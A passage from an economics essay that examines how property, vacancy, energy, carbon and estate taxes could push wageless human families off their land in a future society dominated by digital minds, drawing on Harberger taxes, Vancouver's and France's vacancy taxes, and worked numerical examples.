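An owner can get a similar result by permanently giving up the profitable use. *Farmer turns down $15.7 million offer from data center developers* (Ma, 2026) reports that Mervin Raudabaugh, an 86-year-old farmer in Pennsylvania, turned down 60,000 dollars an acre for 261 acres and sold the development rights to a preservation trust for less than 2 million dollars. An assessor who followed the rule about legal uses would now have to value the land as a farm. The protection would last only as long as the courts upheld the trust's rights.

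Income-based relief, which Americans call a "circuit breaker", limits property tax to a share of the household's income. It helps the people who are short of cash, but it would give 112,500 a year to a family worth 3 million. Voters who owned no land, human or digital, might well resent that.

Deferral is easier to defend because the owner eventually pays. The government adds each year's tax to a debt, charges interest and collects when the owner sells or dies. If the family deferred the whole 125,000 a year at 5 per cent interest and the plot stayed worth 2.5 million, the debt would equal the plot's value in about 14 years. Paying 12,500 a year towards the bill would delay this by only about a year. If the family deferred the whole bill without interest, the debt would take 20 years to reach 2.5 million.

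Rising land values cause the problem, but they also let the family defer the tax for longer. If the plot gained 5 per cent a year, the debt would take 20 years to reach the plot's value, even though the tax would be rising too. If it gained about 10 per cent a year, the interest rate plus the tax rate, the family could defer almost indefinitely. For an elderly couple, even 14 years may be enough, but deferral would not save the home for their children, who would inherit the plot with a debt equal to its value.

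### The growth rates that matter

If the tax rate and discount rate stay constant, the family's tax bill grows as fast as its ground rent. The family can keep paying from its share income if that income grows at least as fast. Otherwise the bill, which starts at half the share income, eventually uses up all of it.

| Yearly growth in ground rent | Yearly growth in share income | Years until the tax takes all the share income |
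|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3% | never |
| 5% | 2% | 24 |
| 5% | 0% | 14 |
| 10% | 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 9% | 76 |

The table's figures are for buyers who don't expect rents to rise. If buyers expect rents to grow by 3 per cent, the first bill is about 17,900 instead of 12,500. With no growth in share income, the family then runs out of money in about 11 years instead of 23. Doubling the tax rate from 5 to 10 per cent would also shorten the time in the second row from 24 years to 14.

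The likelier case depends on the place and the period. Trammell and Patel expect company dividends to rise with automation, while the fraction of income that goes to natural resources may stay low for a long time. During that period, a family with shares and an ordinary house near Kansas City could probably pay its tax, but a family with a house beside a power line in Virginia might not be able to. If the fraction going to natural resources later rose from 5 per cent towards 100, as they think it eventually might, resource rents would grow about twentyfold relative to total income. Families whose dividends had only kept pace with the economy could no longer pay.

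## Taxes that oblige owners to sell at their own declared price

Under a self-assessed property tax, the owner declares a price for the property, pays a percentage of that price every year, and must sell to anyone who offers it. Paying the tax therefore doesn't guarantee that a family can stay in its home, as it does under an ordinary property tax. If digital minds had most of the money, humans who paid the tax every year could still lose their homes.

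The tax needs no assessor, because owners have reason not to declare a price that is too low or too high. The law professor Eric Posner explains in *Property Is Another Name for Monopoly* that an owner who valued a house at one cent would soon have to sell it for that price. An owner who declared an enormous price would be safe from buyers but would owe an enormous tax. After a sale, the new owner declares a price and the same rules apply.

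### From Harberger to *Radical Markets*

The economist Arnold Harberger proposed the tax in 1965, mainly to raise revenue in developing countries whose governments were too weak to value property themselves. Posner and the economist Glen Weyl later wanted it to move property to whoever values it most. In *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017), they object to an owner's power to refuse a sale. An owner who would accept 600,000 for her house might ask for 900,000, hoping for a rich buyer. Someone who would have paid 800,000 then walks away, although both would have gained from a sale at 700,000.

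Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no method of bargaining can prevent every failure of this kind if the owner may refuse and the two sides can't be certain that the buyer values the property more. A government could avoid the problem by owning all the housing and auctioning yearly leases. But a tenant who repainted her flat would have to bid more to keep it, so she probably wouldn't repaint. Posner and Weyl propose the self-assessed tax as a compromise, which they call partial common ownership. The holder is like a tenant whose lease ends when somebody else is willing to pay more.

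Eric Posner and Glen Weyl suggest rates of 5 to 10 per cent a year for most assets, and expect these to cut asset prices by 50 to 75 per cent. They estimate that a 7 per cent tax would collect about 60 per cent of all income from capital, some of which the government could pay out as a basic income. A review for the Cato Institute says their book *Radical Markets* (2018) also proposes 7 per cent, and calls the forced sale of homes "horrific".

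Robin Hanson is more sympathetic. In *Between Property and Liability*, published on Overcoming Bias, he writes that the tax would discourage people from keeping things they don't use and make it easier to combine small plots into large ones. He accepts that it can weaken property rights, but considers an absolute right to refuse a sale an extreme position.

### When an honest price is best

Suppose an owner values her property at v and declares a price p. The chance that someone buys it this year is q(p), which falls as the price rises, and the tax rate is t. On average she gains

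q(p)(p − v) − tp,

which is her profit from a possible sale minus the tax. The same expression can be rearranged as

(q(p) − t)(p − v) − tv.

The last term is the tax on an honest declaration. The declared price doesn't affect it, so the owner tries to maximize the first product, which is zero at the honest price, p = v.

If the tax rate equals the chance of a sale at the honest price, the product can't be more than zero. A higher price makes the chance of a sale smaller than the tax rate, so the product is negative. A lower price makes the chance at least as large as the tax rate, but she would sell for less than the property is worth to her, so the product is zero or negative.

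With a tax of 5 per cent, an owner who adds 10,000 to her declared price pays 500 more a year. If the chance of a sale that year is also 5 per cent, the higher price brings in 500 more on average, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If the chance is 8 per cent, it brings in 800 more, so she does better to declare more than what the property is worth to her. If the chance is 1 per cent, taking 10,000 off the price saves 500 in tax and loses about 100 in expected sale proceeds, so she does better to declare less.

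In *Ownership of the Means of Production*, Weyl and Zhang (2016) proved this result for an owner who is indifferent to risk. They also showed that no single tax rate leads every owner to declare their true valuation, because owners value their property differently and so have different chances of meeting a buyer who will pay more.

Owners who declare an honest price are taxed on the full value of their assets, which discourages improvements. Posner and Weyl imagine an owner who could spend 75,000 to make an asset worth 100,000 more. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, she would keep only 70,000 of the increase, so she would not spend the money. At 10 per cent, she would keep 90,000 and go ahead. Weyl and Zhang recommend a compromise, with a tax rate of about half the rate at which similar assets now change hands. For many assets, the tax would be about 2.5 per cent a year.

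That rule could work badly for humans if lawmakers kept updating the rate. If digital buyers took a fifth of the homes in a district every year, the tax would be set at half that turnover, or 10 per cent. Owners would then declare lower prices, which would attract more buyers and push the rate up again.

### A home that a digital bidder wants

Suppose a family would accept 600,000 for its home, after allowing for future taxes, and a digital bidder would pay up to 5 million to put servers there. The annual tax is 5 per cent of the declared price. If the family honestly declares 600,000, it owes 30,000 a year and loses the home for 600,000 when the bidder arrives. To keep the bidder away, it must declare 5 million and pay 250,000 a year. The family's shares bring in 25,000 a year, so it would have to sell some of them to pay even the smaller bill.

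By its own valuation, the family is no worse off after selling for 600,000. But if it had known the most the bidder would pay, it could have declared slightly less than 5 million and sold for that. Not knowing this costs the family about 4.4 million, which the bidder keeps. Posner and Weyl suggest that the tax might accrue continuously, in which case declaring the higher price for a week would cost about 4,800.

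A family that only suspects such a bidder exists has to gamble. Declaring nearly 5 million adds 220,000 a year to the tax and brings an extra 4.4 million if the bidder buys. The gamble pays on average if the chance of a purchase within the year is above the 5 per cent tax rate. At 10 per cent, the average gain of 440,000 is twice the extra tax, but the family might wait ten years for the bidder and would run out of money long before that. Posner and Weyl think private insurers could pay the tax in return for a share of the sale price. An insurer would also have to guess what the bidder would pay, though it could spread the risk over many homes.

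The register of declared prices would widen the gap in information. Posner and Weyl count it as an advantage that a developer could draw a shape on a map and see the total price of the land inside without alerting the owners. Software could search every register for homes priced too low, while the family might review its own entry once a year. Owners could use software too, and Posner and Weyl expect programs to recommend prices, but a family that relied on one would have to trust whoever ran it.

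Declared prices can also go out of date. If digital buyers bought most of the neighbouring houses in the spring, 600,000 might no longer be enough for a comparable home by the autumn. The sale would then leave the family worse off, even though its declaration was honest at the time. Owners could lose even more by forgetting to declare something. Under one version of the plan, a stranger who found a possession missing from the register could take it for nothing, or report it and collect a bounty when the authorities confiscated it.

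### Declared values in practice

Governments have used parts of this system for centuries. Denmark charged ships in the Sound a toll of 1 or 2 per cent of the declared value of their cargo, and the Crown could buy the cargo at that value. The largest recent trial that Weyl and Zhang know of was in Taiwan, and it followed a plan by the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen. Landowners declared the value of their land, but only the government could force a sale.

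*Self-Assessment of Takings Compensation* (Chang, 2012) analysed data from the Taiwanese scheme between 1954 and 1977. Most landowners declared less than the market value, mainly because the chance that the government would take their land was far below the tax rate. The formula predicts this. If the tax is 1 per cent and the chance of a purchase is 0.1 per cent, an owner who declares 10,000 less saves 100 a year in tax and loses on average only 10 from the lower sale price. Chang later wrote on the Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that his studies of past practice in Taiwan had found systematic under-compensation.

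Posner and Weyl think private buyers would correct this. People may ignore a tiny risk that the state will build a road through their house, but they would notice if neighbours kept losing homes to ordinary bidders. Posner and Weyl are probably right that declarations would become more accurate, though some families would have to lose their homes first.

Taiwan's experience also suggests that a sudden arrival of digital buyers could do unusual damage. After decades with few forced sales, a family that values its home at 600,000 might routinely declare 200,000, saving 20,000 a year at a 5 per cent tax. If anyone had the right to buy, the first digital bidders could take such homes for a third of the value their owners place on them.

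Harberger was writing about tax reform in Latin America, but Posner and Weyl's history of the idea describes no trial there. Recent projects have mostly avoided homes. *Unihedge* (2021) is a design for a prediction market in which traders would declare prices for their positions and have to sell at those prices. In *Redesigning Spectrum Licenses*, Milgrom, Weyl and Zhang propose a similar system for radio frequencies. Weyl and Zhang's *Depreciating Licenses* (2022) proposes one for licences to use public resources. A company that loses a radio licence can be compensated in money more easily than a family that loses its home.

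### Attachment, spite and linked property

Even critics of ordinary ownership have criticised the plan. Lee Anne Fennell, a law professor at Chicago, argued in *Fee Simple Obsolete* (2016) that ordinary American landownership is out of date. Her reason, as *In Defense of the Fee Simple* (2025) describes it, was that owners have a permanent veto over sales, which blocks better uses of city land. Yet in *Property Attachments* (2019), she also criticised Posner and Weyl for wanting to put everyone's belongings permanently up for sale.

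Posner and Weyl reply that strong attachments to property are not very common, and would become rarer if people stopped thinking of themselves as owners. They treat weaker attachment as a gain in efficiency, since an attachment is worth nothing to the next owner. Their reply is a poor answer to people who already love their homes, though it might be truer of a generation that had grown up under the tax.

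They have a better answer about money. If a 10 per cent tax lowered prices by two thirds, the yearly bill would be about 3.3 per cent of the old price, less than the roughly 6 per cent that they say a typical American homeowner pays in property tax and mortgage payments together. Cheaper homes would also help the nearly 40 per cent of American families who rent. But a family that already owns its home outright has no mortgage to save on, and it would lose two thirds of the home's value. Many of the humans living off property in a digital society would be in this position.

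Marginal Revolution's *Should we move to self-assessed property taxation?* (2017) raises another difficulty, that people often demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it. A family might refuse 2 million for its home but be unable to afford a 5 per cent tax on that sum, which would be 100,000 a year. If it could spare only 12,500 a year, it would have to declare a price of 250,000. The declared price would then reflect the family's income more than its attachment to the home, and humans without wages would appear to care little for their homes.

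A rich enemy could also buy a person's property out of malice. Posner and Weyl answer that a low tax on sentimental possessions would let owners protect them cheaply by declaring a high price, and that the victim would at least receive that price. Their reply works for jewellery, which few other people need, but digital buyers might want residential land for commercial reasons. A family can't tell from an offer whether the buyer wants the site or wants to force them out.

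Property that is worth more together than apart raises a more technical problem. Posner and Weyl describe a painting in three panels, each worth 1 million alone but 10 million together. Losing any one panel would cost the owner 9 million, so she would have to declare 9 million for each and pay tax on 27 million. A buyer willing to pay 11 million for the set would not buy it at that price. Posner and Weyl propose letting owners declare one price for the whole set. A family could do the same with its house, garden and driveway, but not with the neighbours' houses or the village school. If digital bidders bought those, the family's home might become much less pleasant to live in, even though the home itself had not changed.

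### Which exemptions would protect a family

Posner and Weyl would give owners a few months to move out. They could also let an owner reserve a period of up to a year or two, during which a buyer could lock in the price but not take possession. These delays would make losing a home less disruptive, but the family would still have to leave.

A right to revise the price after an offer would do more for the family's finances. Under Posner and Weyl's plan, a prospective buyer could pay about 1 per cent of the price to stop the owner from changing it during an inspection. Lawmakers could instead let the owner name a new price once, if she paid five years' back tax on the increase. If the family learned that the bidder would pay up to 5 million and raised its price from 600,000 to that amount, it would owe 1.1 million in back tax but end up about 3.3 million better off than if it had sold at 600,000.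 If it guessed too high, it would owe the back tax without making a sale. A right to revise without back tax would defeat the purpose of the tax, because owners would declare very low prices until somebody made an offer.

A low enough tax rate would let the family stay. Posner and Weyl reason that the waste from overpricing grows with the square of the markup, so a rate well below the chance of a sale still removes much of that waste. The table applies their reasoning to homes of which 5 per cent would be sold each year under honest pricing. It keeps the family's and the bidder's valuations fixed, although a lower tax would raise both.

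| Yearly tax rate | Tax at the honest 600,000 | Tax at a safe 5 million | Share of the waste from overpricing removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 600 | 5,000 | 4% |
| 0.5% | 3,000 | 25,000 | 19% |
| 2.5% | 15,000 | 125,000 | 75% |
| 5% | 30,000 | 250,000 | 100% |

At a tax rate of 0.1 per cent, the example family could declare a price high enough to deter the bidder and owe a fifth of its income in tax. At 0.5 per cent, the tax on that price would take everything the family's shares earn. A rate low enough to protect the family would therefore eliminate nearly all the efficiency the tax was meant to provide, at least for homes.

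Exempting homes from forced sale would be simpler and would protect the family however much the bidder offered. But some worthwhile sales would fail. If the family and the bidder could not agree on a price, society would forgo a gain of 4.4 million. With a single home they would probably agree, since any price between 600,000 and 5 million would benefit both. Buying ten adjoining homes for one project would be much harder. If each owner had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 35 per cent of the time.

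On the proposal's own terms, there is little need to include family homes, because exempting them might lose only a small part of the total benefit. Posner and Weyl say that business assets are worth more than homes, and they estimate a gain of more than 2 trillion dollars from taxing American business assets alone. These figures come from a model, not a trial.

A home exempt from the forced-sale rule would still need an ordinary valuation if it were taxed, and the family could lose it if a high assessment led to a tax they couldn't pay. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to exempt the home from the tax as well or let the family defer payment.

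Lawmakers would also have to define a home. A digital mind could argue that it lives in its server, so a law that exempted every residence might exempt whole data centres. This would protect the digital owners of valuable land and lose far more efficiency than exempting human houses. Lawmakers could limit the exemption to one home per human, up to a maximum area, but digital voters would have to accept a protection they could not use.

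## Taxes on land and energy put to low-output uses

A tenth of a hectare can hold a house and garden or a building full of servers. If lawmakers ranked uses of land by what they produce for sale, the house would come far behind the servers and the garden would come last. Humans would do just as badly if ranked by output per kilowatt-hour. A retired person, for example, uses energy all day and sells nothing. A digital majority that adopted these rankings might put an extra tax on low-output uses to shift land and power to the servers.

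This would differ from the tax Henry George wanted, because a land value tax is the same whether the owner builds a data center or plants a garden. The example family's home also wouldn't rank so low in official statistics, which count the rent that homeowners would otherwise have to pay as part of national output, although they don't include any value for the family's wish to stay there.

Governments already tax homes and land that they consider underused. So far they have done it to get more housing for people.

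### What counts as empty

Vancouver created Canada's first vacancy tax in 2017. According to the City of Vancouver's *2025 Empty Homes Tax Annual Report*, a home is not taxed if it is somebody's main residence for at least six months of the year, if tenants rent it for at least six months, or if it qualifies for one of 11 exemptions. About three quarters of the exempt homes in 2024 had recently changed hands or were awaiting renovation or redevelopment. The tax is charged on the assessed value of the whole property, including the building. The rate began at 1 per cent and reached 3 per cent in 2021, or about 60,000 Canadian dollars a year on the average vacant home.

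Toronto also charges 3 per cent. CityNews' *It's time to submit your Vacant Home Tax declaration in Toronto* (2026) lists exemptions for owners who have died, gone into hospital or moved into long-term care. Every owner has to file a declaration each year, even for a home they live in, and the city may treat the home as vacant if they don't. Vancouver has the same rule. Of the 979 homes it counted as vacant in 2024, 522 were included only because nobody had filed a declaration. Owners can appeal, and Vancouver accepted 700 of the 838 complaints it settled in the year to November 2025. Still, a person who never left home can receive a very large bill for missing a deadline, and this would happen more often to confused elderly people than to software.

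France introduced its tax on vacant homes in 1998, for homes in larger urban areas that had stood empty for more than two years. Housing2030's *Taxing vacant housing based on potential rental income in France* gives the original rates as 10 per cent of a year's rental value, rising to 12.5 per cent and then to 15 per cent after four years of vacancy. If a year's rent is 5 per cent of a home's price, the top rate comes to 0.75 per cent of the price, a quarter of what Vancouver charges. France has since raised the rates and extended the tax to more places.

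Ireland's residential zoned land tax, first due in 2025, takes 3 per cent a year of the market value of land that is zoned for housing and has access to roads, water and other services. Homes that owe the ordinary property tax are exempt. A working farm can owe the tax because the state would rather have houses there. After farmers protested, the government let them apply to have their land rezoned.

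Some of these taxes also depend on who the owner is. The Government of British Columbia (2025) announced that from 2026 its vacancy tax, which Vancouver owners can owe on top of the city's, would be 3 per cent for foreign owners and 1 per cent for citizens and permanent residents. Canada's federal Underused Housing Tax applied only to homes whose owners were neither Canadian nor resident in Canada. *Vancouver's Empty Homes Tax* reports that the federal tax was 1 per cent a year from 2022, and that an act of March 2026 ended it for 2025 and later years.

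Foreign owners can't vote in Canadian elections, which made them easy to tax. If digital voters outnumbered humans, humans would still have votes but might have little more influence than those owners. The foreign owners, though, had left their homes empty and could avoid the tax by renting them out.

### Did the taxes fill the homes?

The economist Mariona Segú studied France's tax on vacant homes by comparing vacancy in places with and without the tax, before and after it began. She used tax records on every dwelling in the country, which Segú and Vignolles (2018) describe in *Taxing Vacant Dwellings*. *The Impact of Taxing Vacancy on Housing Markets*, a summary of the paper she published in 2020, reports that the tax reduced vacancy by 13 per cent, or 0.8 percentage points. Most of the reduction was in long-empty homes, most of which became main residences.

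By the city's own count, the share of Vancouver homes that were vacant fell from 1.18 per cent in 2017 to 0.49 per cent in 2024, though the city admits that the tax's effect is hard to separate from other changes in the housing market. *Vancouver's Empty Homes Tax*, a 2024 study by Gherardo Caracciolo and Enrico Miglino for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, compared taxed and untaxed areas using census data. It found that the tax had cut vacancy by about a fifth, from 7 per cent to 5.5 per cent, but had no effect on rents or new building. British Columbia introduced its own tax in 2018, which may account for some of the fall.

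These studies show that owners respond to a tax on idle property, but that many pay the tax and leave the home empty. They provide little evidence of how a family would respond to a tax on living in its own home. The owner of an empty flat can avoid the tax by renting it out, while a family that lives on its plot would have to move out.

The tax can also rise quickly. Two Vancouver councillors proposed increasing it in steps from 3 per cent to 9 per cent by 2030, according to Head Topics' *Vancouver Councillors Propose Staggered Empty Homes Tax Hike*, a summary of a television report. At 9 per cent, the owner of an average vacant home would owe about 180,000 dollars a year and would have paid the home's entire value in a little over 11 years. The economist Tsur Somerville called the plan heavy-handed. In December 2026 the council narrowly voted to ask its staff for advice before deciding,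 as Jäger (2026) reported in *Vancouver city council narrowly opts to delay vote on tripling empty homes tax*.

### Brazil's ladder

Brazil's constitution of 1988 lets a city expropriate idle land as well as tax it. A federal law of 2001, the City Statute, sets out the steps. The city first orders the owner to subdivide the land, build on it or use it. If the owner doesn't comply in time, the city can raise the property tax every year for five years. The rate can't more than double from one year to the next or exceed 15 per cent. After five years the city may expropriate the land and pay for it in government bonds, which it redeems over up to ten years.

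Suppose the example plot were idle, had a value of 500,000 and had been taxed at 1 per cent.

| Year | Highest rate allowed | Tax on the plot | Total paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 4% | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 8% | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| 4 | 15% | 75,000 | 145,000 |
| 5 | 15% | 75,000 | 220,000 |

By the third year the tax exceeds the family's income from its shares, and by the end of the fifth the family has paid 44 per cent of the plot's value and can still lose it. Cities have seldom gone that far. The bonds need the federal Senate's approval, and an owner can stop the process at any point by building.

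The definition of "underused" may be the most important part of the Brazilian law for human owners. A plot is underused if the owner has built less on it than the minimum in the city's master plan. The city can bring more land under the law by raising that minimum, without changing the tax.

### How far could "underused" stretch?

Present laws strongly protect occupied homes, because most of these laws are meant to house people. The City of Vancouver (2026) says its tax aims to return property to use as long-term rental homes for people who live and work in the city, so a house used only for servers would count as empty by that standard. Local politics in Canada is also moving against data centres. Omstead (2026), in *Data centre moratorium coming to Toronto city council*, reports that Oakville and Mississauga have temporarily stopped approving large ones and that a Toronto councillor wants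 to do the same. Ontario has proposed a separate electricity rate for data centres so that households don't pay to supply them.

A digital majority would have to replace the purpose of these laws as well as raise the rates. Parts of this have precedents. In 2013 the British government cut housing benefit for working-age tenants in social housing by 14 per cent if they had one spare bedroom and by 25 per cent if they had two or more. Opponents called it the "bedroom tax". It cut a subsidy rather than taxing owners, but it did treat occupied homes as underused.

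Governments have also come to treat some gardens as tax avoidance. In Vancouver, developers lowered their property tax by turning vacant building sites into temporary community gardens and dog parks. Head Topics' *Vancouver Moves to Close Tax Loophole on Vacant Land* puts the city's loss on ten such sites at about 900,000 dollars in 2026, and says the council wants to limit how long the gardens can stay. The council has a good reason, since the sites are meant for housing, but digital lawmakers could give the same reason for taxing a family's vegetable patch in a district they had zoned for computing.

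Suppose they classed any plot as underused if its present use was worth less than half as much as its best use. The example family's site is worth 25,000 a year as a home and 250,000 a year as a site for servers. With no land value tax and a 5 per cent discount rate, the plot would sell for 5 million. An underuse tax of 3 per cent would then cost the family 150,000 a year, six times its income.

The family would get much more from selling under the underuse tax than under a land value tax, because a buyer who planned to install servers would never owe the underuse tax and so would not subtract it from the price. The family could sell for the full 5 million, buy shares, and earn 275,000 a year. But it could not afford to rent a similar site. A landlord who let one to a family would give up 250,000 a year from servers and owe 150,000 in underuse tax, so he would need to charge 400,000. A tax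 like this could leave humans rich and still force them out of every site that server operators wanted.

### What a body costs to run

A resting human uses about 100 watts, roughly as much as an old-fashioned light bulb, which comes to 876 kWh a year. German households pay an electricity tax of about 0.02 euros per kWh. At that rate, the tax on the energy a person's body uses would be less than 18 euros a year.

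People need far more energy than their bodies burn. Farmers, food companies and shops use several times as much energy as the food they sell contains, and heating and transport add more. World energy use averages roughly 20,000 kWh per person a year, or 23 times what a body burns at rest. The American average is roughly 75,000 kWh.

The table shows the tax per kWh that would ruin the example family, assuming it has four members, companies pass the whole tax on in their prices, and the family doesn't cut its energy use. The last column shows the tax that would ruin the family if it needs 15,000 of its 25,000 income for other necessities and so has 10,000 to spare.

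| Energy taxed | kWh a year for four people | Tax per kWh that takes all 25,000 | Tax per kWh that takes the spare 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting bodies only | 3,504 | 7.13 | 2.85 |
| Heating, electricity and a car (assumed) | 20,000 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| All energy, at the world average | 80,000 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| All energy, at the American average | 300,000 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

A tax on only the energy used by the human body would have to be extremely high to matter. A general energy tax of 0.13 per kWh could push the family into poverty, even if the law never mentioned humans. Data centres might pay the same rate without much trouble. A data centre that earned 0.50 per kWh after its other costs could pay a tax of 0.30 per kWh and stay open. At that rate, the family would owe 24,000 if it used energy at the world-average level.

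Digital minds would also have reason to dislike an energy tax. If computing used 99 per cent of the world's energy, it would pay 99 per cent of the tax, and an em whose wages only just covered its power would be ruined before a human family was. An energy tax therefore threatens humans mainly if lawmakers exempt computing. Sweden did something close to this from 2017 to 2023, when it taxed large data centres' electricity at a small fraction of the household rate to attract investment.

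Land for food could become a bigger expense than power. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland and pasture per person, or 2.4 hectares for a family of four. A solar farm might generate 600,000 kWh a year on one hectare, so the land that feeds the family could supply about 1.4 million kWh a year, around 400 times what the four bodies use at rest. Much of the world's pasture is too remote for solar panels to be worth building. But if demand for power pushed the rent of farmland up to 5,000 a hectare per year, the rent included in the price of the family's food would come to about 12,000 a year, nearly half its income, even without a tax. A special tax on farming as a low-output use would add to that.

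### Carbon, breath and cattle

A carbon tax is the best-known charge on everyday consumption that is based on a real harm. Carbon dioxide from burning fuel warms the climate, and whoever burns the fuel doesn't otherwise pay for the damage. Under President Biden, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that damage at about $190 a tonne. Fossil fuels and industry emit about 4.7 tonnes per person a year worldwide and about 14 in the United States. At that rate, a family of four would owe about $3,600 a year at the world average and about $10,600 at the American one.

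The second sum is over 40 per cent of the example family's income, so even a tax that matches the damage done can cause hardship. But the family can reduce a carbon tax by heating its house with clean electricity, and it would owe almost nothing once everything it bought was produced with clean energy. Switching to clean energy wouldn't reduce a tax on energy itself.

In rich countries, a carbon tax by itself usually takes a larger share of income from the poor, because they spend more of their income on fuel and power. Suppose one household earns 20,000 and emits 10 tonnes, and another earns 200,000 and emits 40. A tax of 100 a tonne takes 5 per cent of the first household's income and 2 per cent of the second's. If the government splits the 5,000 raised equally between them, the poorer household gains 1,500 overall and the richer one loses 1,500.

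Canada paid back most of its consumer carbon charge in this way, with rebates that depended on family size instead of fuel use. The country's Parliamentary Budget Officer found that the average household got back more than it paid in the charge. The charge was still unpopular, and the government dropped it in April 2025. Digital minds could also dilute an equal rebate by copying themselves, just as they could dilute a dividend.

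Another way to protect the poor is to tax necessities less. For most of the past three decades, Britain charged value added tax of only 5 per cent on household fuel and zero on most food. Economists often object that this is wasteful, because the rich get the lower rate too and buy more. But for a family without wages, a lower rate has the advantage over a rebate of not depending on a payment arriving.

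Carbon accounts leave out human breath. A person breathes out roughly a kilogram of carbon dioxide a day, or a little over a third of a tonne a year. But plants took that carbon from the air not long before the person ate it, so breathing adds nothing to the total over time. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change guidelines that governments use to count their emissions leave out the carbon dioxide livestock breathe out for the same reason. Carbon accounts do include the fuel burned to produce and transport the food.

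Denmark nevertheless plans to tax greenhouse gas emissions from livestock. Under a 2024 political agreement, farmers will pay 300 kroner per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent from 2030, rising to 750 kroner in 2035. A 60 per cent deduction lowers the effective rates to 120 and 300 kroner. The tax is aimed at methane, which cattle belch and manure gives off. The carbon in this methane also comes from plants, but it traps far more heat as methane than it did as carbon dioxide, so the emissions do add to warming. Farmers can reduce their tax by changing the feed or keeping fewer cows.

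A farmer can keep fewer cows as an ordinary business decision, but a human family that faced a levy on its own bodies would have no comparable choice. The carbon in a body could not justify a ruinous levy either. At $190 a tonne of carbon dioxide, the tax on the roughly 13 kilograms of carbon in an average adult would be about $9, charged only once. A tax on the atoms in a body high enough to threaten a person's life would have to be thousands of times greater than the climate damage.

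### Altman's comparison

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, compared the energy needs of humans and AI at an event in India on 20 February 2026. The Indian Express' *‘Humans use lot of energy too’* (2026) reports that he had been asked how much energy ChatGPT uses per query. He thought critics were unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question, because "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human", including 20 years of food and the evolution of the 100 billion or so people who have ever lived. He said AI had probably already caught up with humans in energy efficiency if training was excluded for both.

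His claim about single questions is plausible. In 2025 Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours, which a resting person uses in about 12 seconds. This is the company's own figure, and long tasks use much more. One critic quoted by the newspaper calculated that a person's food over 20 years, at 2,000 calories a day, contains about 17,000 kWh. The critic put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at an estimated 50 million kWh, equal to the food energy needed to raise about 3,000 people. OpenAI has not published the actual figure.

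The result depends heavily on what one counts. If the 20 years include all the energy a person uses, the same training run takes as much energy as raising 125 people at the world average, or about 33 Americans. A trained model can also serve many people, and 50 million kWh spread over 100 million users is half a kWh each. If the energy used in human evolution is counted at all, it should count on both sides, because developers trained the model on human writing.

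Altman didn't suggest taxing people for their energy, and he agreed that AI's total energy use was a fair concern. Other people could use his comparison to rank humans as inefficient machines for answering questions. But a person uses the 100 watts whether or not anyone asks him anything. Replacing a human adviser with an AI saves none of the adviser's food, so it reduces total energy use only if the adviser stops, for example, driving to work or heating an office. Counting 20 years of meals as energy used to produce answers makes sense only if the person was raised to produce answers. Several people who responded online objected to comparing a tool with the people it is supposed to serve.

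### Damage and existence

The price a family pays for energy already covers the harm that supporters of a tax on human energy use might cite, which is that every kWh the family uses is one that servers can't have. If servers will pay 0.40 for a kWh, the family has to pay 0.40 too, and the seller is no worse off for supplying the family. Likewise, a family that keeps land it could sell gives up the sale price. George would say that the family owes the community the rent of the site, but it would owe the same rent with servers on it. Outbidding others or refusing to sell to them doesn't damage them in the way smoke does, so there is no remaining harm for an extra charge on low output to cover.

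A tax on damage should be no higher than the cost of that damage to others, and everyone who does the same damage should pay the same amount. If a gas-fired data centre and a family's gas boiler each emit a tonne, their owners should owe the same. A government that taxed the family and exempted the data centre would need some other justification. A government that set the rate by how much land or power it hoped to free would no longer be taxing damage.

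It also matters whether people can respond to the tax without giving up something they need to live. A family can insulate its roof, but it can't reduce the power a resting body uses much below 100 watts. By Ramsey's rule, that would make this energy ideal to tax. Lawmakers can protect it with a tax-free allowance. South Africa, for instance, has a policy of giving poor households 50 kWh of free electricity a month. If the example family used 80,000 kWh a year and each member had a tax-free 10,000 kWh, a tax of 0.30 per kWh would cost it 12,000 instead of 24,000. The family would need a larger allowance, or a rebate, to be comfortable.

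Digital minds could also ask for a tax-free energy allowance, and their case would be hard to dismiss. An em can slow down to save power, but it always needs some, so taxing that minimum would also be a charge for existing. Giving every copy an allowance would reward copying, as an equal dividend would, but that is no reason to tax human metabolism. If the power came from a polluting plant, a carbon tax on the plant would already cover the damage, whether a family or an em used the power.

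## Taxes that fall due at death

Lawmakers could raise the tax on what owners leave when they die, which would tax humans and spare digital minds without mentioning bodies, homes or energy. An estate tax takes a share of everything the dead person owned, before the heirs divide it, while an inheritance tax takes a share of what each heir receives. Britain calls its tax an inheritance tax but charges it on the estate, as the UK government's *Agricultural property relief and business property relief changes* (2025) explains. Germany taxes what each heir receives, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2026), the German parliament's research service.

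The law for either tax could use the same wording for every owner. But software doesn't age, and a digital mind that kept backups might never die, so it might never owe the tax. Companies don't die either, but people currently own them, and the tax applies to their shares when those people die. It wouldn't apply to shares owned by digital minds that never died.

### Forty per cent once a generation

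The headline rate in Britain is 40 per cent. If one generation follows another every 30 years, a family keeps 60 per cent of its fortune each time. A yearly tax would have the same effect at a rate of

1 − 0.6^(1/30),

or about 1.7 per cent.

Suppose a human family and a digital mind that never dies each start with 500,000, and each fortune grows by 2 per cent a year after spending. The family pays 40 per cent in tax at the end of every 30 years.

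| Years | Human family, after tax | Undying owner | Family's fortune as a share of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 100% |
| 30 | 543,000 | 906,000 | 60% |
| 60 | 591,000 | 1,641,000 | 36% |
| 90 | 642,000 | 2,972,000 | 22% |

The family gets slightly richer but ends up with about a fifth of what the digital mind has. As with a yearly wealth tax, the growth rate does not affect the last column if both fortunes grow equally fast. If the digital mind's fortune grew by 4 per cent a year and the family's by 2, the family would have about 17 per cent as much after 90 years even without a tax.

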